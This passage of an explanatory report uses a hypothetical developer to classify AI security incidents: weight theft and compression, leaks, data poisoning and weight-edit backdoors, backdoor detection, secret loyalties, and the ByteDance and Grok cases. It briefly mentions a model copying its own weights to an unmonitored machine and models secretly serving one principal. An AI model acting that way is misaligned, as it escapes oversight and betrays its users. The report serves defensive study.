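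An inference server normally sends out very little by comparison. Brown and colleagues estimated that someone who gets ten pages of text a day from a model receives 240,000 bits. At that rate, two terabytes is a day's text for about 67 million people. If Norwell's servers send that much extra data to an unfamiliar address overnight, somebody ought to notice. The intruder can send it more slowly but must then stay hidden for longer. The SolarWinds attackers stayed hidden for 14 months, which would have been enough time to send two terabytes about 23 times at 10 megabits per second.

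The large size of weight files is less help in detecting theft inside a training cluster, where moving a whole checkpoint is routine, and no help when an employee walks out with the weights on a drive. In the employee's case, the evidence would have to come from records of who read the files and what devices they plugged in.

Norwell could also cap how fast data leaves the servers that hold Tern. RAND reported a "heated debate" about such caps, which some experts considered very useful and nearly free, and others ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Who is right probably depends a good deal on what the model produces. On Brown and colleagues' estimates of use, 10 megabits per second, spread evenly over the day, would carry text for 3.6 million people but half an hour of daily video for only about 93.

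### Compression makes the file smaller

These times assume the thief sends the weights at full size. Companies already compress weights to run models more cheaply, usually by storing each number less precisely. Their compressed models have to run quickly and well straight away, but a thief can accept a badly damaged model and repair it later with more training.

Brown and colleagues measured how much this shrinks the file. They compressed two versions of Qwen2, an open-weight model, then restored and retrained them. The scores are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%.

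| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| 7 billion weights | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

The researchers describe the result at 1.15 bits as 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The small model lost only 1.6 points at that level. The larger one lost 22 points at 11-fold compression, but it was also retrained on only 50 million word fragments, against a billion for the small model. It's hard to tell from this how a model of Tern's size would fare.

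The paper's compression figures of 100-fold and above have weaker support. The researchers shrank Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, about 160-fold and could still reconstruct numbers close to the originals. They did not run full evaluations of that model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the reconstructed model would have worked.

They then estimated how compression would affect the theft of a model with 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes. They assumed that the intruder already had the unencrypted weights, could use only a small part of the service's ordinary outgoing traffic, and made the file 32 times smaller. They also assumed a fixed 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day, so the chance of getting the whole model out is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of days the transfer takes.

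Under the paper's assumptions, at the highest share of traffic considered, a thief would need about 6,000 days to steal the full-size file if the service sends only text, and about 188 days to steal the compressed one. Compression raises the thief's chance of success from under 1 per cent to 83 per cent. If the average user also receives one image a day, compression cuts the time from 118 days to under four and raises the chance of success from 89 per cent to over 99.

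The result depends heavily on the chance of detection, which is a guess. At 1 per cent a day, the 188-day theft would succeed only about 15 per cent of the time. The researchers acknowledged that they had not accounted for greater activity raising the chance of detection. The 32-fold compression is also more than they showed to work well on either Qwen model. Still, the direction of the result is hard to dispute, because a smaller file takes less time to send.

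An investigator therefore can't safely rule out theft just because no transfer was as big as the original file. Compressed 32-fold, Tern would take up about 63 gigabytes and take 14 hours to transfer at 10 megabits per second. The compressed copy would also contain different numbers from Norwell's file, so a check for an exact match would miss it. It would still be stolen, since the thief made it from the weights.

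### Recognising a stolen copy

If a thief publishes Tern, Norwell can download the files and compare them with its own. If the thief has altered the copy, Norwell may need a watermark, which is a faint pattern that the owner adds to the weights in advance. Brown and colleagues put a watermark in one layer of a model to record when and where that copy was made. They could still read the whole record after a modest amount of further training, but they did not test the watermark against someone trying to remove it.

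A watermark can show which of Norwell's copies leaked, and so which servers or people to investigate. It also distinguishes theft from distillation, because a model trained only on Tern's answers would not carry a pattern hidden in Tern's weights.

Norwell can't inspect the weights if the thief offers the model only through an online service. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggested training the original model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase. The owner could then type the passphrase into a suspicious service and check whether it gives that response.

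Neither method works if the thief keeps the copy private. Banerjee thought a state would be unlikely to publish a stolen model, since revealing the theft would harm it diplomatically. An intelligence agency could use Tern for years on its own machines, and Norwell's only evidence would be any traces the intrusion left in Norwell's logs.

### Llama and Mistral: leaks without a break-in

RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, "and arguably two", referring to Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both models' weights certainly got out, because anyone could download them, but it is less clear that anybody stole them.

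Llama was at or near the frontier when it leaked. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta had been giving it to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and planned to release it openly anyway. As he understood it, one person who had the weights simply published them. He did not consider the leak a major security event.

The Mistral model appeared online under the name Miqu. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it spread from the forum 4chan and equalled or beat Mistral's best open model in most early tests. People speculated about whether Mistral had leaked it deliberately. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then explained that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him as saying the company had "distributed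 quite openly" a compressed and watermarked version. He seems to have taken the leak lightly, suggesting on the page where the files appeared that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

In *Might consider attribution*, the discussion that followed his suggestion, one commenter called Miqu "a STOLEN model" and criticised people for celebrating. The commenter had a point, because Mistral had not agreed to publication and could not recall the files, just as if a burglar had taken them. Trade-secret law can also treat disclosing a secret as wrongful when the person had promised to keep it.

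But by these accounts, neither leak was a hack, because nobody had to get past a security barrier. It also seems better to call them leaks than weight theft, because Meta and Mistral had already let copies out of their control, and in each case someone who lawfully held a copy passed it on. This distinction also explains how RAND could count a leaked model while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft.

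The answer changes if the recipient was only looking after the weights. Suppose Norwell puts Tern on a cloud company's servers under a contract that requires the files to stay inside a locked system, and one of the company's technicians copies them to a private drive. That is weight theft, even though the technician was allowed in the building, because the technician broke the control Norwell had kept through the contract and the locks.

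### Insiders and imperfect copies

The same reasoning covers Norwell's own staff. A researcher who is allowed to load Tern at work, but copies it to a drive and takes the drive home, has stolen it. The theft is complete when the drive leaves the office, whether or not the researcher runs the model or shows it to anyone. If the researcher instead copies Tern to a work laptop against the rules and leaves the laptop in the office, Norwell still controls the copy, so this is a security violation but not yet a theft.

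Partial copies are harder to judge. If Norwell stores Tern in 40 files and an intruder steals nine, those nine contain real weights but will not run as Tern. Brown and colleagues assumed that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one, which seems right for most purposes. But the compression experiments show that a copy need not be perfect to be useful, and someone with 39 of the 40 files might well be able to repair the model by training it further. A reasonable rule is to record any stolen part as a partial theft, with the share taken, and to count the model as stolen only if the stolen part could be made to work at reasonable cost. Norwell's engineers can test this by trying to rebuild Tern from the same files.

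An unfinished checkpoint usually runs, though less well than the finished model, so copying one out is weight theft. It may be more dangerous than its abilities suggest if the thief took it before Norwell trained it to refuse harmful requests. The record should state the checkpoint's stage of training, because some forecasting questions count only checkpoints that meet a threshold.

Older models are stolen in the same way, though people disagree about how much the theft matters. Banerjee argued that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, a thief gains little from even the best closed weights. By that reasoning, an older model is worth even less. Nevo was more worried about misuse. He argued that if a model can help someone do something terrible, it makes no difference that its developer has a better one a few months later.

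Banerjee also lists the model itself as a possible thief, which might copy its own weights to a machine where nobody monitors it. Whether the thief was a model or a person, Norwell would look for the same evidence that a copy had left.

### Stolen code and research ideas

News reports of "stolen AI" often concern something other than weights. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), a machine-written database entry, describes how a group called TeamPCP took 450 repositories of Mistral's source code and training data and threatened to leak them if no one bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems were unaffected, and the entry does not mention weights. Mistral's weights have leaked on another occasion, but not through a hack.

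People also sometimes cite the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, as theft of an AI model, but the files he took would not have let anyone run one of Google's models. They described how to build and run the machines that train models. US prosecutors charged Ding in 2024 with taking confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

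Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) looked at the theft of research ideas in a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They use "algorithmic insights" to mean new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a rival learned eight months' worth of Norwell's techniques, it could in principle train an equally good model with half the computing. The rival would still have to train that model, whereas a thief with Tern's weights could use Tern at once.

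Proving that an idea was stolen is also quite different from proving that weights were. An idea can leave in a conversation, in a photograph of a screen, or in the memory of someone who changes jobs, so there may be no transfer to look for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors, and the people they consulted rated the human ones as highly feasible for every class of attacker. The study sets out five security levels for insights, which build on the levels for weights. A company might reasonably choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

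The two kinds of theft can overlap. Stolen weights reveal a model's architecture, but Banerjee thought they would reveal little else about how the developer made it. He added that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the developer's secrets too. An investigator who finds stolen code should therefore check whether weights were also stolen, but shouldn't report that they were without separate evidence.

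### Confirmed thefts up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed theft of a leading AI developer's closed weights. The Fireworks AI breach comes closest, but the unfinished models involved belonged to its customers, and the company has not confirmed that copies left its systems.

That record provides little evidence about undisclosed thefts. RAND noted that most groups that settle into a network for the long term go undiscovered for years. Many of the national-security experts it consulted also said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

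## Establishing that a model was tampered with

A theft leaves Norwell's own copy of Tern unchanged, but tampering changes how Tern behaves for its users. To establish tampering, an investigator has to show that something changed and that nobody with the authority to approve the change had approved it. Permission matters because companies regularly alter their own models, and an approved update can look much like an attack to someone who sees only the weights.

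### Four routes to an altered model

An intruder who can write to Norwell's storage can edit Tern's weight file or replace it with one from a poisoned model they trained elsewhere.

An attacker can also poison the training data by adding text that teaches Tern an unwanted behaviour. Norwell's own software then writes the change into the weights. Much of a model's training text comes from the public web, so the attacker may not need to enter Norwell's network.

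Someone who can change the training code, the program that adjusts the weights, can make Tern learn badly from good data. An attacker can also leave the weights alone and change the software around them. An obvious target is the system prompt, the standing instructions that Norwell's software places before every conversation.

| Route | Strictly, tampering with weights? | Broadly, tampering with weights? | Where to look for evidence |
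|---|---|---|---|
| Editing or swapping the weight file | Yes | Yes | A comparison with a trusted copy; storage logs |
| Poisoning training data | No | Yes | The stored training data |
| Changing training code | No | Yes, if the weights come out different | The code's version history; a repeat of the training run |
| Changing instructions or surrounding software | No | No | The version history of the prompt and software |

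The strict reading of tampering counts only direct changes to the stored or loaded weights. This makes cases easier to decide, because the only question is whether someone altered the weights themselves. The broad reading also counts unauthorised changes to the data and code that produce the weights. It seems better for most purposes, since Tern's customers get the same insecure code whichever way a backdoor got in. But even the broad reading excludes code that only halts a training run, because that harms availability without altering a model.

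Changing a system prompt is not tampering with weights on either reading, though it may well be tampering with the product. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses a definition broad enough to cover such changes. It requires AI systems to be "free from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise their outputs or behavior".

The words "secret or unauthorized" also cover changes made by people who have the authority to change a model. Suppose Norwell's chief executive has engineers train Tern to favour her interests and tells nobody else. She may have the power to approve any training run, so the change may have been authorised, but it was still secret.

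Someone who poisons public data may not have broken into anything. IAPS gives the example of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 reportedly placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, trained on the text, and users could then get past its safety guardrails. Banerjee, who wrote the IAPS report with Onni Aarne, had given a different account in an earlier blog post, in which the model was xAI's Grok 4, the text was jailbreak material that Pliny had posted on X, and the effect was unintended. He also wrote that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned repositories. He may have learned more before the report came out, but the example is weak support for the claim that attacks are already happening. If Pliny never meant to alter Grok, the event looks more like carelessness in collecting training data than tampering.

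### What a hash or signature proves

A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file. A toy version might multiply each digit in the file by its position and add the results. For the digits 5, 2 and 8, this gives 5 + 4 + 24 = 33. If someone changes the 2 to a 3, the result is 35, and anyone who wrote down 33 will notice. But the digits 7, 1 and 8 also give 33, so a forger could easily get past this check. Cryptographic hashes such as SHA-256 are so long and so hard to reverse that nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

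Norwell creates a digital signature by signing the hash with its secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from the holder of the secret key.

Suppose an outsider plants poisoned documents on the web in January, and Norwell unknowingly trains Tern on them. Training ends on 1 March, and Norwell signs the finished file's hash, which begins with 9c41. On 10 March an intruder replaces the file on an inference server with a backdoored version whose hash begins with 07e8. The next morning the server recalculates the hash, finds it doesn't match the signed one, and refuses to load the file. Norwell now knows that the file changed after 1 March and can restore the original.

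The original also contains whatever Tern learned from the documents planted in January. Norwell signed it after that poisoning, so its hash still begins with 9c41, its signature is valid, and the check that reveals the swap can't detect the poisoning.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) points out that a hash's usefulness also depends on where the person checking it gets the expected hash. If Norwell keeps the expected hash in the same folder as the file, an intruder can replace both. An intruder who steals the signing key can also sign a tampered file.

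A mismatch isn't proof of an attack either. A faulty disk can change a file, and so can an engineer who compresses Tern to make it run faster. Norwell therefore needs a separate signed hash for every version it approves. A mismatch also doesn't show how much changed, since altering one weight and replacing all of them both produce a completely different hash.

IAPS recommends checking the model in use against a reference hash at regular intervals. This is much harder during training, because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed file to compare. Norwell could record the weights, data and settings at each step, but IAPS expects that to create major storage problems. IAPS thinks a promising alternative is to make training runs that auditors could repeat exactly, though this needs more research.

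### How many documents it takes to plant a backdoor

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), that would mean 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of typical length. Bigger models train on more text, so on this assumption they would be harder to poison.

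Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training data. The documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally without it.

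The researchers measured how much more unpredictable the models' text became when the trigger was present, and counted a rise of more than 50 points on their scale as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every size of model, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet needed no more poisoned documents. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

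The team got a similar result with a more worrying behaviour. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained the existing model further on a smaller set of examples) to comply with harmful requests when they came with a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

It isn't clear how far this carries over to a model like Tern. With a trillion weights, Tern would be about 77 times the size of the largest model in the study. Anthropic described the backdoors as simple and the behaviour they trigger as low-stakes, and a backdoor that inserts subtle security flaws may take more examples. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted early survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor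 that made the model switch from English to German.

Still, the result means that poisoned documents can be hard to find. If Norwell's filter caught 99.9 per cent of them, an attacker would need about 250,000 documents to get 250 through. IAPS calculated that, for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, those 250,000 documents would be less than 0.0003 per cent of the training text.

The best proof of poisoning would be to find the documents and then show that a model trained without them lacks the behaviour. Training Tern twice would be very expensive, so Norwell would probably have to use a smaller model. Banerjee suggests that developers who can guarantee that nobody has altered their stored data could instead run the whole dataset through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which would reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. That would also be expensive, and they might need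 to know what sort of misbehaviour to look for.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Many organisations use models whose training data they have never seen, so they can examine only the finished model. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, started a programme called TrojAI to develop ways of examining such models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods.

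Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the investigator has other models to compare them with, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing and was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions.

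Neither method solved the problem for large language models. Reese and colleagues call these models a "security crisis" because they have too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They also found no reliable way to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model, so Norwell would do better to restore a clean checkpoint.

The programme also found what it calls natural trojans. A model may learn a false shortcut by itself, such as treating whatever stands on grass as a cow, and somebody can exploit that shortcut just like a planted trigger. To show that anyone tampered with Tern, an investigator therefore needs evidence of how the misbehaviour got into the model, as well as an input that causes it.

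Two papers from November 2026 looked at changes in the weights themselves. In one, Tanveer altered about 5,600 of the 2.78 billion weights in Phi-2, or 0.0002 per cent, in five and a half minutes. The altered model then produced a chosen word when the prompt contained a trigger. On all eight ordinary test prompts, its most likely next token matched the original model's.

This complicates IAPS's view that direct edits to the weights are a lower priority because they leave clear traces. IAPS had cruder edits in mind, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, which noticeably damage a model. Tanveer's edit did almost no visible damage on those eight prompts. But it stood out clearly in a comparison with the original weights, so a developer who keeps a trusted copy of its model can detect such an edit much more easily than someone who has only the altered file. The edit was also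 more noticeable in GPT-2, a much smaller model, whose predictions changed a great deal.

Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without a trusted copy, and ran it on 22 files. It labelled four of the five backdoored files "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean files, so the "suspicious" label doesn't help an investigator distinguish backdoored files from clean ones. The scanner labelled no clean file "backdoored", but 17 clean files are too few to show that such false alarms are rare, and Tanveer used these same files to develop the scanner.

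*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) used many more clean models. Bulut imagined a team that trusts a base model and receives a fine-tuned version from a supplier. A script compared the two sets of weights and wrote a one-page summary of the words that the update affected most. A language model then read the summary and a short description of what the update was supposed to do. The backdoored updates made the fine-tuned model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address.

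| Updates to a model with 270 million weights | Flagged from the weight summary |
|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers retrained | 40 of 47 |
| Clean, all layers retrained | 7 of 320 |
| Backdoored, but the description allowed the change of address | 1 of 47 |
| Backdoored adapters (small add-ons to the model) | 0 of 48 |

Because backdoors are probably rare, even a false-alarm rate of 2.2 per cent can produce more false alarms than real finds. If one update in 1,000 is backdoored and the rates hold, a company that checks 1,000 updates can expect about 22 false alarms and slightly less than one real find. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself establish tampering.

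The method also missed every backdoor that changed just one character of the address. The same language model did slightly better when it compared the two models' outputs on six example tasks, flagging 46 of the 47 backdoored updates and 41 of the 48 adapters. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it and tried to evade it.

His third result matters most for definitions because the same 47 updates, with identical weights, were attacks under one description and a requested change under another. An investigator therefore can't tell from the weights alone whether a change was tampering, and needs a record of what the model's owner asked for.

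### Secret loyalties and the case for more attention to integrity

IAPS compares the three security properties as follows.

| Property | Example of a threat | IAPS's view of current defences |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Stealing a model's weights | RAND's study and related work cover part of the problem |
| Integrity | Planting a backdoor in a leading model | Too little attention |
| Availability | Flooding a data centre with traffic | Market incentives deal with it well |

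Its argument for the middle row is largely about incentives. Outages cost a company money straight away, so companies work hard to prevent them. Companies also have a reputation to protect, but a backdoor can go unnoticed for a long time, because a model learns its behaviour from data and there is no suspicious line of code for a reviewer to find. RAND's study left integrity out, and IAPS found no comparable guide to tampering.

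IAPS distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The form of subversion that worries IAPS most is a secret loyalty, where a model works towards the interests of a particular person or group (the principal) and hides this from everyone else. An ordinary backdoor activates only when triggered, while a model with a sophisticated secret loyalty could look for opportunities in many situations and choose its own methods. IAPS thought that models did not yet have the abilities this would require but might soon.

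A secret loyalty doesn't need an outside attacker. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, includes company executives among those a model could secretly serve. It also mentions a leading, publicly deployed model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

Detecting tampering may well be less urgent than preventing theft. The known cases are few and mild. Banerjee himself found no attack on early training data that had succeeded in giving a model a meaningful political bias. He also noted that a backdoor triggered by many situations will probably show up in testing, while one triggered only by an obscure phrase can't do much harm. According to IAPS, ordinary criminals have little financial reason to tamper with models because they can earn more from ransomware or from stealing weights.

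Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, later added five advantages that defenders have:

- The defenders may be able to use the attacker's method on a model of their own and learn what traces it leaves.
- An attacker will probably need an AI research assistant to do the work, so the company can monitor what its staff ask such assistants to do.
- One attacker is unlikely to get into every company, so models from different developers can check each other's work.
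- A company that catches a disloyal researcher can dismiss that person, which makes a second attempt much harder.
- There are perhaps 25 principals worth worrying about most, and up to 2,000 if the list includes all the technical insiders, so testers can look for loyalty to each one.

Banerjee called the first of these advantages a weak claim, meaning that such a detection method is possible but not necessarily likely. The third disappears if one company gets far ahead of the rest, which he considered more likely than not.

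Banerjee was also comparing secret loyalties with misalignment, where a model develops goals that nobody intended, and not with theft. His list gives reasons to think that work on secret loyalties would succeed, which is, if anything, an argument for doing more of it.

It is also unclear how well the testing would work. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* estimated that auditors who see only a model's answers could probably catch a secret loyalty today. But in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances. Audits that looked only at the models' answers caught few of them, while checks of the training data worked well. Because detection is this unreliable, the small number of known cases is weak evidence that tampering is rare, and IAPS's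 complaint about the lack of attention seems fair.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media described an intern who had sabotaged AI training at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Fortune (2024) reported that the posts put the damage at up to $10 million. ByteDance had dismissed the intern, Tian Keyu, in August. It called the most dramatic figures greatly exaggerated, but sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team shared its resources. It also said the tampering had disrupted a research project but had not affected any official projects.

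Tian gave his account on a podcast in October 2026. Yang (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying he had GPT write a program to stop or freeze another intern's jobs. He said he used it about five times over roughly ten days, and denied that this was "poisoning". If that is all he did, he attacked availability, because the other intern lost time and computing but no model was altered.

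Five former colleagues then published a much more serious account under their own names. According to the summary in *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (君泽, 2026), they said the sabotage had started in March 2024. They accused Tian of adding random noise to the weights of a text encoder, the part of an image generator that turns a written description into numbers. That would be tampering on the strict reading. They also said he had changed training code so that a model learned in the wrong direction while its logs looked normal, which would be tampering on the broad reading. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) warned that this timeline rests mainly on one side's statements and that Tian had not yet responded to the new details.

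A court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages. ByteDance has appealed, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). The ruling doesn't settle how to classify the case, because either stopping a colleague's jobs or altering weights could breach an internship agreement.

Better evidence may exist. According to Huxiu, the text features came from Flan-T5, a model that Google has published. If ByteDance kept the file that the team was using, an investigator could compare its hash with the public version's, then subtract one set of weights from the other to look for noise. That would show whether someone had altered the file, and the storage logs might show who. To test the alleged changes to the training code, the investigator could repeat part of a run with and without them.

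The terms used in this case are also confusing. Chinese media call the case "poisoning", although the main allegations concern code and weights, not harmful training examples. The colleagues also accused Tian of leaving a "backdoor" on a shared drive, meaning a way to send commands to the computers rather than hidden behaviour in a model.

### Grok's system prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of X asked it about unrelated subjects. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. According to xAI, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from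 changing them without review, and set up 24-hour monitoring.

If xAI's account is right, the incident didn't change Grok's weights, so a hash check on the weight file would have found nothing wrong. The case is a loss of integrity as IAPS defines it, but not tampering with weights, even on the broad reading. It was also easy to repair, because xAI only had to restore the earlier prompt.

The best evidence in a case like this is the prompt's version history, which should show what changed, when, and from whose account. Outsiders had to rely largely on xAI's explanation. The behaviour fit that explanation because it appeared suddenly and stopped quickly, which is easier to achieve by editing a prompt than by retraining a model. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders check, but they still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

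An attacker could also change both the prompt and the weights. IAPS points out that a malicious system prompt could contain the phrase that activates a backdoor. An investigator who finds an altered prompt should therefore examine the weights too.

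## Counting an intrusion that does several things

Suppose an intruder gets an account that can both read and write Norwell's checkpoints, copies Tern on Monday and plants a backdoor in the original on Tuesday. Norwell has suffered one break-in, but it must now watch for a stolen copy and repair an altered model. People who keep statistics on hacking had to decide how to count such intrusions long before model weights were a concern, because an intruder in an ordinary database can also steal some records and change others.

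### VERIS

VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing) is a standard questionnaire for describing security incidents. The US telecoms company Verizon created it and uses it in its annual report on data breaches. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Mapping Methodology* lists its four main questions: whose actions affected the assets, what the actions were, which assets they affected, and how. An incident can have several answers to each question, so Norwell's break-in would count as one incident with a loss of confidentiality and a loss of integrity.

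VERIS's *Security Attributes* divides effects into six properties instead of the usual three, pairing confidentiality with possession, integrity with authenticity, and availability with utility. An owner loses confidentiality when an unauthorised person actually observes the data. It loses possession when it no longer has exclusive control of the data, or cannot prove that it does. Investigators also record whether the incident disclosed non-public data. They answer "Potentially" for a stolen laptop with unencrypted files and "No" for an encrypted one.

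A "Yes" requires some indication that an unauthorised person viewed or accessed the data. By that standard, an outsider who opens Tern's weight files has caused a disclosure even if no copy leaves Norwell. The standard suits a list of phone numbers, because anyone who has read the list has the numbers. But nobody can run a model just by having viewed its trillion weights, so for a model it matters much more whether a copy left. An investigator using VERIS for models would have to add that question.

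Unauthorised use is an awkward fit. The nearest term in VERIS is probably misappropriation, which counts as a loss of authenticity.

The labels on a form also don't show how they relate to each other. VERIS's overview warns that the labels are only associated within an incident. For example, an outsider might bribe a Norwell employee to switch off the logs, then steal Tern without further help. The form would show an external actor, an internal actor and a loss of confidentiality. A researcher counting thefts by insiders might wrongly include the incident.

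Verizon's *How to read this report* (2024) uses "incident" for any event that compromises an asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and reserves "breach" for a confirmed disclosure of data. An intruder who plants a backdoor in Tern and takes nothing has therefore caused an incident but not a breach, although most people would call it a breach.

VERIS allows only one primary victim per record. Spitler (2017), in *This framework ain't big enough for the both of us*, explained why with the example of a dental office. Malware on the office's computer captures the office's banking password, and a thief uses it to wire $51,201 out of the office's account. The dentist needed better protection against malware, and the bank needed a second login check. A single record with two victims would make it hard to tell which victim had which failure, so Verizon's researchers split such a case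 into two linked records. Spitler allowed some freedom in using the framework, as long as people apply it consistently.

### ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy

ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker does. Each column, called a tactic, represents an attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting in or taking data out, and lists techniques for achieving it. The final column, "Impact", covers effects, including the theft of intellectual property. ATLAS's case studies list an attacker's techniques in order, so one incident can have a dozen labels.

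The US standards agency NIST published a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in 2025. It mainly sorts attacks by the attacker's objective, which is the closest it comes to sorting by effect. The objectives are making a system unavailable, violating its integrity, compromising privacy and, for generative models, enabling misuse. The taxonomy also sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they happen and by what the attacker knows and can control. Because it classifies attacks rather than incidents, it doesn't limit how many labels an incident can have, and an intrusion that contains two attacks would naturally get two.

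The four events at Norwell fit the three schemes roughly as follows. This matching is an interpretation, since none of the schemes uses exactly these four categories.

| Event | VERIS effect | ATLAS technique | NIST class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use | Authenticity (misappropriation) | AI Model Inference API Access | None for a stolen key; misuse if the user defeats safeguards |
| Weight access | Possession, or confidentiality if someone opens the files | Full AI Model Access | None; access is a means of attack |
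| Weight theft | Confidentiality and possession | Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Model extraction, but only through queries |
| Tampering | Integrity | Manipulate AI Model; Poison Training Data | Model poisoning; data poisoning |

The last column has a gap because the NIST taxonomy covers attacks that exploit how machine learning works, and copying a file over a network is ordinary data theft. Someone who used only that taxonomy could therefore miss weight theft altogether. ATLAS includes weight theft and separates it from extracting a model through its interface.

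### What computer-crime law separates

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has separate offences for obtaining information and for causing damage. Section 1030(a)(2) of title 18 applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds the access they have, and thereby obtains information. Section 1030(a)(5) applies to damage, which the Act defines as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. Copying Tern leaves the original complete and working, so on a plain reading it is not damage, whereas planting a backdoor is. Prosecutors can charge both offences over one intrusion.

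Courts have sometimes departed from the plain reading. In *Shurgard Storage Centers v. Safeguard Self Storage* (2000), a federal judge in Washington state held that copying trade secrets could impair the integrity of data that nobody had changed. The Supreme Court's *Van Buren* decision supports the plain reading, because it described damage and loss under the Act as technological harms, such as corrupted files.

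The Act helps much less in separating weight access from weight theft. A Senate committee wrote in 1986 that observing data counts as obtaining information, so an outsider who opens Tern's files and one who takes them may have committed the same offence. Section 1030(a)(4), which deals with fraud, does exempt a person who obtains only the use of a computer, if that use is worth no more than $5,000 in a year. The charges that thieves run up on stolen AI keys can easily exceed that limit.

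The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime that about 80 countries have joined, makes a similar distinction. Article 2 requires members to criminalise intentional access to a computer system without right. Article 4 covers damaging, deleting, deteriorating, altering or suppressing data, and Article 5 covers seriously hindering a system. The intruder who copied Tern and then planted a backdoor would have violated Articles 2 and 4. No article covers copying stored data as such, although Article 2 lets a country require proof that the intruder meant to obtain data.

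Both laws therefore support treating tampering as a distinct event, but neither gives much reason to separate access from theft. A prosecutor who wanted to separate those two would probably turn to trade-secret law.

### The case for distinct events

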